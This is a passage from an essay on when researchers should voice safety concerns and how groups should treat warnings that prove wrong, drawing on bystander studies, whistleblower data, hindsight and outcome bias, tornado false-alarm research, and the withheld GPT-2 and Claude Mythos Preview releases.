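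Later work supports the general finding but limits it. In 2011 Fischer and colleagues combined more than 105 studies with over 7,500 participants and confirmed that people help less when others are present, though the difference was smaller when the need for help was clear. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, quotes a study of video footage from several countries which found that bystanders usually intervene in real fights, and that someone is more likely to help when more people are present. A possible misuse of an unpublished method is harder to recognize as a danger than a fight is.

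Those who stayed silent do not seem to have been unusually timid or callous. According to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a summary of this research, measures of personality and background had little influence on whether people in the seizure experiment helped. A lab probably cannot solve the problem just by hiring braver people.

### Does AI need a fire alarm?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, used the smoke experiment to explain why so few people were acting on them. He argued that a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He expected no such signal before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), so people waiting for one would go on doing nothing.

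Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, agrees that embarrassment discourages caution but rejects the explanation about alarms, because people often ignore real fire alarms. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a detector rang and the student sitting with actors still did not leave. In the 1979 fire at the Woolworths store in Manchester, all ten people who died had been in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals before leaving. She thinks that when alarms do work, they mostly wake people or alert them to a fire they cannot see. In other cases, people leave because the noise is unbearable or because someone in authority will be angry if they stay.

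Grace's evidence on this point is mostly videos, Twitter posts and her own experience, and she does not claim it is more than that. The smoke experiment did not test the idea that an alarm frees people from embarrassment. Grace also lists dangers that people took seriously without a single moment of shared alarm, including the hole in the ozone layer and the early experiments that combined DNA from different species.

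Grace thinks concern normally grows through conversation. Someone tentatively asks whether anyone else can smell burning, another person sniffs and agrees, and a third gets up to look. Conversation can also reduce concern. Grace was once with colleagues in a foreign city when they heard a very loud bang. They joked about bombs, answered each other with more jokes, and changed the subject, while she secretly looked for news on her phone. On her account, each joke tested whether the others were worried, and anyone who was worried learned that the group was not.

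This explains how a field can become more concerned over time, which Yudkowsky's picture of people sitting in the smoke does not. It does not show that a field will become concerned soon enough, and Grace suspects that AI will not. It also makes colleagues' first reactions more important, because the conversation may end if the person who asks about the smell of burning gets a laugh. Grace recommends meeting even concerns that sound wrong "with kindness and curiosity instead of laughter", which is close to what Leahy had asked for two years earlier.

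She is less sure that fear is what embarrasses people. She finds it about as hard to correct a professor's equation in front of a class, or to wear a cape in public, though neither would make her look frightened. She suspects she would even hesitate to leave a room full of people if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. One explanation she suggests is that a person who acts differently from a group is implicitly asking the others to follow, and it is painful when they don't. If so, saying "I'm going outside, but I'm an unreasonably cautious person" should make it easier to leave, whereas it should make leaving harder if people mainly want to hide their fear. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the answer matters for how researchers phrase their concerns. A researcher might do better to say that she wants to check something herself than to ask the whole group to stop.

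Grace also doubts that the groups in the smoke experiment were wrong, since there was no fire and people who are alone may be too quick to worry. Latané and Darley could measure how much company changed people's behavior, but not how much caution was right. Similarly, a research group's silence is poor evidence either that its work is safe or that its members are suppressing their fears.

### Evidence from working groups

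In 1996 Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, published a study of medication errors in eight hospital units. The units whose nurses rated their managers and working relationships most highly had higher rates of detected errors, though she had expected better-led teams to make fewer. An observer who knew neither the error rates nor the ratings found that staff in some units talked openly about mistakes while staff in others feared blame, and the open units had more recorded errors. Edmondson concluded that good teams were reporting more of their mistakes. She could not prove this with only eight units, but the result is a reason not to judge a lab by how few concerns its staff raise.

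Edmondson then developed the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members will not be punished for speaking up. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) she studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback, and people outside the teams rated their performance higher. A meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups, and found that psychological safety was associated with learning and information sharing. Most such studies use questionnaires and cannot easily show whether feeling safe leads a team to speak openly or whether speaking openly without coming to harm makes it feel safe.

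Scientists may also speak up but understate what they believe. Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate Change Prediction*, compared earlier climate projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated several important effects, including sea level rise. They proposed that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession prizes restraint and dispassion and because critics had often accused them of alarmism. The pattern fits Morris's model well, but it may have other causes, since ice sheets were hard to model and scientists sometimes left out effects they could not yet quantify. Other people, and even the scientist herself, can also mistake such caution for rigour.

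### What people suffer

The best measurements of reputational damage concern scientists whose own work turned out to be wrong. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu and colleagues (2013) took scientists who had retracted an article and compared their earlier papers with closely matched papers by others. After a retraction, citations of the earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 per cent a year, but there was no such loss when the scientists had reported the error themselves. Azoulay and colleagues (2017) found that citations of earlier work dropped by about 10 per cent after a retraction. The drop was larger for eminent scientists than for others if the cause was misconduct, but not if it was an honest mistake.

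Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) gave 281 published scientists scenarios in which another team failed to replicate a finding. Participants overestimated how much this would harm the original author's reputation, and they thought better of authors who admitted they were wrong than of those who did not. But the colleagues in these scenarios were imaginary, and people may be less generous to a real one who has made them lose a year's work. Citations are also a narrow measure, since they don't show whether a researcher has lost friends. Still, the results are mildly encouraging for someone who may have to withdraw an unfounded concern.

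Lubalin and colleagues (1995) surveyed people who had alleged misconduct in federally funded research in the United States. Of the 68 who replied, more than two-thirds reported at least one bad consequence. Often they were pressured to drop the allegation or were accused in return, and a smaller number lost jobs or research support. Most said they would still do it again.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides the most detailed recent figures. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Whistleblowers are insiders who report danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, though two or three of the 30 were outsiders. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, and about a fifth concerned safety violations. Because the records have gaps, the figures are given as ranges. The lower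 figure includes only confirmed cases, and the upper one adds the unclear cases.

Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment. Between 20 and 30 per cent unjustly lost their jobs, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed 43 to 57 per cent of careers, made little or no difference to 23 to 40 per cent, and helped 17 to 30 per cent. Erin Brockovich, for example, who exposed pollution by a Californian energy company, received $2.5 million from the settlement and became a well-known campaigner. Many of the harms fall outside people's careers. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, half of whom reported health problems caused by stress, such as insomnia and panic attacks.

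In these cases, whistleblowers' fear of retaliation was roughly in line with how often it happened, though the comparison is crude. Beri and Baker could establish whether that fear had weighed on the whistleblower in 18 of the 30 cases, and it had in 13 of them (72 per cent). They could establish whether retaliation followed in 27 cases, and it did in 17 (63 per cent). Social pressure, or the prospect of losing status, was also a deterrent in at least 14 cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 12, so a lab that promises not to punish anyone has dealt with only some of the reasons for silence.

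So scientists appear to overestimate the penalty for having been wrong, while whistleblowers are roughly right about the penalty for accusing an employer. A researcher who raises a safety concern in good faith is somewhere between the two. She is usually talking about other people's work, and they may lose something if she is right, but she need not accuse anyone of misconduct. None of these studies followed people in her position. How colleagues treat her probably depends on whether they take her concern as a question about the work or as an accusation against them.

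Selection effects make the real penalty still harder to judge. Beri and Baker included only famous cases in which the report succeeded. Half of their whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, and at least 83 per cent eventually told someone outside it. A concern that a manager dealt with on the first day would rarely reach a list of notable whistleblowers, so the sample probably exaggerates how often speaking up leads to retaliation. It also leaves out people who were too afraid to speak, and people who were fired and whose warnings nobody believed, who may have suffered most.

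A researcher deciding whether to speak up has to rely on a similarly skewed sample. She has probably read about people who left AI companies after a public quarrel over safety. She is much less likely to have heard about a colleague who raised a concern, got a sensible answer within a week, and went back to work.

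## When a concern is worth raising although it will probably prove wrong

A researcher who is willing to risk her standing still has to decide whether her doubt is worth anyone's time. Suppose she thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that her group's new method is dangerous. Her concern will almost certainly prove wrong, but her colleagues may still be better off hearing it if checking takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent.

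### The group's threshold and the speaker's

Suppose, for illustration, that the danger is real with probability p and would do harm H = 1,000. Examining the concern takes effort c = 1, measured in the same units, and if the danger is real, the examination prevents the harm with probability d = 0.5. If the units are days of a specialist's time, the examination takes her one day and the harm equals about four years of her work.

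Each examination costs 1 and saves p × d × H on average, which is 500p. The group therefore gains from examining a concern whenever

p > c / (dH) = 1/500 = 0.2%.

The speaker has her own costs and benefits to weigh. Suppose she gains r in standing if the danger proves real and loses k if it does not. If she cares only about her standing, she speaks when pr is greater than (1 − p)k, which means

p > k / (r + k).

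If she would lose as much by being wrong as she would gain by being right, she needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. If she would lose a tenth as much, she still needs to be about 9 per cent sure. Her threshold would match the group's only if the loss were about one five-hundredth of the gain. A concern with a 10 per cent chance of being right is worth 49 to the group on average, after subtracting the effort of examining it, yet she would keep it to herself if her possible loss equalled her possible gain. Even fairly mild ridicule can therefore suppress concerns that a group would badly want to hear.

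Even a correct warning may reduce people's trust in her somewhat, as it does in Morris's model of the honest adviser. In that case r would be negative, and she would have no reputational reason to speak, however confident she was. Many people speak anyway, presumably because they care about the harm itself.

Suppose the group hears 100 concerns, each with a 1 per cent chance of being right, and examining them all costs 100. On average, one concern is right, and examining it has an even chance of preventing a harm of 1,000. The expected saving is therefore 500, for a net benefit of 400, even though about 99 of the 100 concerns prove unfounded.

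Through luck, a group's result can differ a lot from the average. If the concerns are independent, the chance that the group spends its 100 days and prevents nothing is 0.995 to the hundredth power, or about 61 per cent. A group in that position might conclude that the people who raised the concerns were a nuisance.

### Too many concerns

By the same arithmetic, examining every concern can cost a group more than it saves. Suppose the group penalises nobody for raising concerns and filters none out, and colleagues raise 10,000, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of being right. On average, one will still point to a real danger, so the examinations will still save 500, but they will now cost 10,000.

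A quick first look can change this. Suppose a colleague spends about ten minutes on each concern, or 0.02 units of effort, and passes on the 100 most plausible ones for full examination. The first looks take 200 units and the examinations 100, so the group spends 300 to save 500. But this assumes that she always passes on the real danger. If she misses it half the time, the average saving drops to 250 and the group loses again. Unfamiliar dangers are probably the easiest to dismiss in ten minutes, so a group that relies on first looks should sometimes examine a few of the rejected concerns in full.

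A first look is also worthless if no result could change what the group does. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described such a case to 41 students. A woman has a 5 per cent chance of cancer, and she and her doctor agree to treat it at once only if the chance reaches 20 per cent. An X-ray detects 80 per cent of cancers but gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of healthy patients. A positive result would raise her chance only to about 17 per cent, so the X-ray cannot affect the decision. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students' average ratings were still 11 to 17 for the doctor who ordered the X-ray, depending on how the case turned out, and below zero for the doctor who skipped it. People seem to approve of checking for its own sake, so a lab could easily set up a safety review that everyone likes even though it never changes a project.

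### Why nothing happened

The example so far treats every concern as right or wrong, but a feared harm might not occur for several reasons. Somebody may have examined the concern and refuted it, which is the only case where it is unfounded. It may have gone untested, perhaps because the group dropped the project for lack of money. It may have been premature, as some people now say of the concerns about GPT-2, and the danger may arrive later with a stronger version of the same technology. Or people may have acted on the warning and removed the danger.

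Colleagues who judge only by whether harm followed will penalise the speaker in all these cases, including the last. In the worked example, half of the real dangers end without harm because the examination succeeded. The better a group is at preventing harm, the less credit such colleagues give for warnings. If the speaker gains r only when the harm occurs and loses k otherwise, her threshold for speaking doubles. It rises from 9 to 18 per cent when k is a tenth of r, and from 50 to 100 per cent when k equals r, in which case she never speaks.

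This mistake is easy to avoid when an examination turns up an obvious fault, because everyone can see what would have gone wrong. It is much harder to avoid when people repair a large system in advance. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so 2000 could look like 1900. Organisations spent the late 1990s correcting their systems, and very little failed when 2000 began.

People still disagree about why the millennium bug caused so little disruption. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, put the worldwide cost at hundreds of billions of dollars and judged most of it unproductive or at least misdirected. Oren (2020), in *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, argues that people who felt misled were badly mistaken. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* gives evidence for both sides. Russia, China and some small African countries had spent little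 and had few problems, but minor glitches showed that the faults were real.

The comparison between countries is the best evidence that the alarm was exaggerated, but countries that spent little may have depended less on old computer systems or bought software that had already been corrected. Researchers could have tried to separate these explanations, but Quiggin writes in a later blog post, *Y2K*, that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed work on how grave the problem was or what the alternatives would have cost. He adds that programmers in large organisations remember a huge effort that fixed plenty of bugs, while most other people remember a false alarm. Small businesses and schools often waited until something broke and then fixed it. Quiggin had correctly predicted that there would be few critical failures anywhere, and says that people like him got "vindication, but no credit".

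The programmers and Quiggin may both be right. Many programs did contain the fault, and some organisations surely needed to correct it before the deadline, but the claim that nearly everyone had to do so looks much weaker. A single warning often contains several claims, so colleagues who ask whether "the concern" was right may find no single answer.

Two searches for unnecessary regulation suggest that people call warnings false alarms more readily than the evidence allows. Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate risks that are minor or do not exist. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts, found 88 cases that people had proclaimed to be false alarms, and set out to classify those that had been mislabelled. The European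 Environment Agency had earlier looked for unnecessary precautions to include in a report on neglected warnings. It found no examples strong enough, according to edie's article *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, and named the year 2000 problem as one to examine later. The agency was mainly collecting warnings that had been neglected, so it may not have searched as hard for unnecessary precautions.

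### Judging a warning after the fact

When somebody has clearly refuted a concern, colleagues may unfairly judge the person who raised it because they now know the answer. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, explain that people who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. Some students learned no outcome. Others read a final sentence that presented one of the four as what had happened, though for most groups it was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given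 the account.

Students who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while students who were told the British had won gave it 57 per cent. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Asking people to set their knowledge aside helped very little. The average gap was still 9.2 points when he told students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and 8.7 when he asked them to guess what uninformed students had said.

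These experiments were about events that happened, whereas an unfounded concern is about one that did not. Fischhoff describes a related study that is closer to that situation. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events on the trips. They later remembered their estimates for events that never happened as lower than they had been. In the same way, colleagues who thought a concern quite plausible in March may think in September that they never believed it. They may then decide that the speaker had no reasonable grounds and so did not act in good faith.

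Hindsight bias is well known, but its size is less certain. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, with smaller effects for real events than for almanac questions. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's paper. One, with 890 participants, succeeded and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two failed, though both also dealt with depressive symptoms and may overlap. One of these, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no reliable difference. The bias probably exists, but it may not explain every harsh verdict on a colleague.

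Baron and Hershey studied a different error, outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out even though they know the exact odds. In their first experiment, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the medical cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. When the experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

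Another of their experiments bears more directly on trust. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for them both, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. The classmate chose once from an ordinary deck and once from a deck whose mix of colours nobody knew. Among students whose classmate began with the unknown deck and won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing classmate had chosen better. That classmate had drawn a black card from the unknown deck, which was a good reason to switch to the ordinary one, while the winning classmate had drawn a red card and had good reason to stay.

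This finding has held up better than Fischhoff's. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Those who saw a success rated the decision between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who saw a failure. The difference was 0.64 even among people who said that outcomes should not count. A concern with a 1 per cent chance of being correct will prove wrong 99 times in 100, so if colleagues judge warnings as these people judged surgery, the person who raises it will nearly always look foolish, even if she was right to speak.

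Baron and Hershey point out, however, that if we do not know what a decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that she decided badly. Colleagues who never learned why a researcher was worried can therefore reasonably think a little less of her when the concern proves wrong. She can prevent this by writing down her evidence, and how likely she thinks the concern is to be right, when she first raises it. Roese and Vohs add that people can rightly use hindsight for present and future decisions, but not to judge what somebody should have known earlier. A group that has refuted a concern should take the next one like it less seriously, but it should not pretend the answer was always obvious.

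A written record may also counter hindsight bias better than good intentions do. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on Fischhoff's experiments, reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it.

### Scoring a record of warnings

If people attach probabilities to their concerns, colleagues can judge many warnings together. The usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the danger was real and 0 if it was not, so lower scores are better. A 1 per cent warning that proves wrong scores 0.01², or 0.0001, while a 90 per cent warning that proves wrong scores 0.81. A colleague who merely counted failed warnings would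 rate both speakers the same.

The score, for which lower is better, also gives people a reason to be honest. A researcher who believes the chance is p but states q can expect to add (q − p)² to her score. If she believes 1 per cent but says 30 per cent to get attention, she adds about 0.084 on average, hundreds of times what an honest 1 per cent warning adds when the concern proves wrong.

Suppose three colleagues each judge the same 100 concerns, one of which turns out to be real:

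| Stated chance, every time | Score when the danger is not real | Score when it is real | Average over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.8020 |

The Brier score makes it easy to identify someone who exaggerates by always saying 90 per cent. But the careful worrier scores barely better than the person who dismisses everything, even though following her advice would gain the group 400 on average in the earlier example. The score doesn't account for how bad the harm would be, and when dangers are rare it hardly distinguishes a small probability from none, so it is a poor way to identify people worth listening to about unlikely disasters.

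Colleagues cannot score a concern as right or wrong if nobody tested it, and if the group acted on a warning, the absence of harm does not show that the warning was wrong. They can partly avoid this problem by asking for a different forecast, such as the chance that an examination will find a specified fault, which they can check whether or not anybody is hurt.

### What the calculation leaves out

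The calculation treats the cost of examining a concern as fixed, but the few people able to examine it may be busy, and d will fall if repeated false alarms make them less attentive. Raising the concern can also do harm by drawing attention to a dangerous method. The cost also depends on which kind of respect the speaker wants. If colleagues must hold back their work at a cost of 100, the group's threshold rises from 0.2 to 20 per cent, so a 1 per cent doubt can justify a day's examination but not a long pause.

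The most serious omission is disagreement among colleagues about p and H. The worried researcher may put p at 1 per cent, while the one whose paper has to wait may put it at 0.1 per cent. The group should examine the concern if her figure is right and ignore it if his is. When the danger has no precedent, neither has a record that could show whose figure is right.

Disagreement about H, the size of the harm, can be even wider. If she thinks the harm would be a million instead of a thousand, the threshold falls to 0.0002 per cent, and almost any scenario she can describe will pass it. People who worry about catastrophes can reasonably say that this is correct, since the harm really would be enormous. Their critics can reply that a rule doesn't help a group choose what to examine if anyone can satisfy it by imagining a worse disaster. Part of this disagreement comes from differing values, and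 better forecasts would not settle that part.

The two researchers may still be able to agree on what to do. With the original harm of 1,000, an examination is worth up to half a day at his estimate of 0.1 per cent and up to five days at her estimate of 1 per cent. If someone can devise a check that takes a morning and has the same chance of preventing the harm, both should want it without either having to persuade the other.

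## What false alarms cost, and when a penalty is justified

A group that examines every plausible concern needs its examiners to look as carefully at the hundredth as at the first. If the first ninety-nine were false alarms, the examiners may expect another and miss a real danger. The colleagues who raised those false alarms will then have done some harm, even though they all spoke in good faith. This is the best argument for penalizing people who raise unfounded concerns, and it depends on how much false alarms dull examiners' attention.

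Most of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, because American forecasters issue many tornado warnings and can check afterwards whether a tornado came. About three in four of those warnings were false alarms.

### Crying wolf about the weather

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in that ratio (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent.

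These effects are large, but they don't show that forecasters should warn less, because false alarms and the length of notice affected casualties about equally. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have since raised their threshold for warning, which makes them more likely to miss a storm. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in reducing false alarms, though his earlier results suggest that the gains and losses would roughly cancel.

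For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people, most of whom lived where forecasters had issued a tornado warning in the previous few weeks, and asked what they had done. This is more direct evidence than casualty figures, which cannot show whether anyone ignored a warning. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any action were about 18 per cent lower.

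The people interviewed had hardly noticed the false alarms, however. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency at one or two out of ten, although in most of the areas more than half of warnings were false. These ratings did not predict what people did, so if false alarms made them less careful, it was not because they were keeping count. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in some other way that the study missed. Only 11 per cent of the households in the sample took part, which is another reason for caution.

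*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings, based on four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents reported taking action, and people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report it. But the average ratio was almost 90 per cent, and about 30 per cent of those surveyed lived where every recent warning had been false. So few people lived where warnings were reliable that the surveys could easily have missed a difference.

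Experimenters can control the number of false alarms directly. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes in more detail. Students played a manager who decides each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 per cent. Most of the students got advice from a computerised aid during 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing. LeClerc varied how readily the aid recommended salting and analysed the decisions of 354 students.

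| Aid recommends salt when the chance of frost is at least | Recommendations that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students acted as they would have without any advice. The most cautious aid lost some of its influence, as the cry-wolf theory predicts. The least cautious aid lost all of it, probably because students had seen it miss most of the freezing nights, yet they still said they trusted it most. The two middle settings differed little. Lim and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence against a false-alarm effect, while LeClerc calls it rich evidence for one, and part of the table supports each reading.

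Telling students the probability of frost helped more than reducing false alarms did. Among students whose aid used the ideal threshold of 20 per cent, seeing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and led to better decisions. Raising the threshold to 30 per cent to reduce false alarms, without giving probabilities, made no significant difference. A researcher with a small doubt can therefore state her probability instead of waiting until she is surer.

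It is less clear how far these findings apply to research groups. The experiment tested false-alarm rates between 53 and 68 per cent, and the tornado studies covered areas where most warnings are false, but a concern with a 1 per cent chance of being right will nearly always prove false. People may also forgive a false alarm more easily when they were the ones in danger. Those surveyed by Lim and colleagues said that false alarms left them relieved and grateful, and no angrier than a tornado warning did. A researcher who postponed a paper because it might hurt strangers has less reason to feel relieved when the concern proves false.

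False alarms probably weaken people's response somewhat, though not in every setting, and staying silent is also dangerous. Mackie (2016) points out in *'Deaf Ears'* that officials who worry about tiring the public may delay a warning or play down the threat. A research group that constantly talks about false alarms might teach its members to delay or play down their own concerns.

### What colleagues lose

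Warnings take up people's time even if nobody stops listening to them. Between 1996 and 2004, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide tornado warnings, at a cost of $2.7 billion, according to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*. Forecasters can save some of that time by warning only the people near a particular storm. Similarly, a researcher can save her colleagues time by naming the experiment that worries her instead of warning about the whole field.

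The delay from a false alarm usually affects people other than the person who raised the concern, and nobody compensates them for it. Six months may only irritate a professor, but a doctoral student whose funding ends in the spring may lose her chance at a job, particularly if a rival group publishes first. If the work would have led to a treatment, patients also wait longer for it.

A false alarm can also damage a colleague's reputation. Saying that a chemist's method would help a poisoner suggests that the chemist was careless, even if the speaker doesn't mean that. People who hear the warning may never hear the refutation, and some who do will still remember that there was a problem with his work. The chemist did nothing wrong, so by ordinary standards of fairness he has a better claim to protection than the person who was mistaken about him.

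An unfounded concern always burdens someone. A community that promises never to penalise the person who raised it has decided that others will bear the whole burden, and it should at least admit this to them. That burden is a stronger objection to the promise than the annoyance of false alarms.

The promise also attracts people who aren't worried. Suppose a rival wants six months to catch up. If colleagues defer to every concern and never penalise anyone, he can get that delay by writing a memo that raises one. He may not have to lie, since almost any new method has some conceivable misuse. Each such memo makes colleagues more suspicious of later ones, including those from people who are sincerely worried.

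### Dissent that harms science

Philosophers of science have faced a similar problem with dissent. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner ask when disagreement with a scientific hypothesis hinders knowledge more than it advances it. They argue that organised climate scepticism, their main example, has forced researchers to spend time answering weak objections and made some afraid to defend their conclusions as firmly as they should.

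They propose that dissent is harmful when four conditions all hold. First, wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences for society. Second, the dissenting research violates the established standards of its field. Third, the dissenters will not accept risks to producers, such as the cost of an unnecessary regulation, and so shift risks to the public, such as damage from an unregulated hazard. Fourth, the producers and the public are largely different people.

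A typical safety concern does not meet these conditions. The person who raises it is usually too willing, if anything, to burden producers for the sake of public safety. The account fits a company scientist who uses shoddy research to deny a real hazard much better than it fits a nervous postdoc. To apply to alarmists, the test would have to be reversed to ask whether the speaker ignores the field's standards and imposes heavy burdens on others for a very small gain in safety. Some false alarms would meet that test, including the rival's memo.

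Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), reply that nobody can apply such conditions reliably. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how bad an outcome would be, who should bear which risks, and what the standards should be. Some valuable dissent consists of showing that the accepted standards are poor. Motives are hard to discover, and a person with bad motives can be right. De Melo-Martín and Intemann fear that trying to identify harmful dissent will also discourage the useful kind, and they would rather have scientists make their institutions more trustworthy.

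Suppose five in every hundred concerns are insincere, and a panel judges sincerity correctly nine times in ten, which seems generous. On average, it will catch 4.5 of the five insincere speakers and wrongly condemn 9.5 of the 95 sincere ones, so about two-thirds of the people it penalises will have spoken in good faith. The panel could demand stronger proof, but then more insincere speakers would escape.

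The objection is less persuasive when dissenters break a rule that everyone can see. A panel can find out whether a researcher invented her data or refused to disclose her evidence, though it may never learn whether she meant what she said. Biddle and Leuschner's condition about standards is therefore the most useful part of their account for judging safety concerns, though it cannot settle every case.

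### Warnings that also advertise

Many researchers dismissed OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as advertising. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since criticised competitors for what he called "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured performance*. He had a commercial interest in making that criticism.

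Biddle and Leuschner's conditions give a mixed result here. A company that withholds its own model accepts a risk to itself, the producer, to protect the public, which is the opposite of what they condemn. But its warning could also lead to rules that burden smaller competitors while the company gains attention and perhaps customers. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's reply also applies, since outsiders can't know an executive's motives and a sincere warning can still sell the product. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who called such an announcement "a great way to build buzz" but said he expected the caution to be justified this time.

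It seems better to judge a company's warning by what the company has let others check. An individual with a worrying hunch may have no way to test it, but a large lab can publish its evidence or let outside specialists examine the model. If the lab could do this safely but refuses, colleagues can reasonably discount its warning without proving it insincere.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a test of credibility

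Willison was referring to Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. No major developer had withheld a model as too dangerous since GPT-2, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Some of the same people were involved in both warnings. Dario Amodei, who ran Anthropic, had been OpenAI's research director in 2019, and Jack Clark had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. If the GPT-2 warning had left them with no credibility, the response to the Mythos announcement should have shown it.

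Anthropic offered much better evidence than OpenAI had. In 2019 OpenAI gave the public some samples of text and a prediction about what people might do with more such text. In 2026, as The Decoder describes, Anthropic pointed to specific faults in widely used software. One was a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and an automated tool had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed two in several hundred attempts.

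The terms of access also differed. OpenAI had shared its larger models with only four research groups. Anthropic gave Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could fix important software before attackers found the flaws. It promised up to $100 million in free use, after which the partners would pay for the model, so the restricted release was also a commercial launch to large customers.

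OpenAI's staged release took about nine months, while Anthropic set no timetable for Mythos. Anthropic planned to develop safeguards on a less risky Claude Opus model first and to make models like Mythos widely available only once the safeguards were ready. Security professionals would be able to apply for an exemption if the safeguards interfered with their work.

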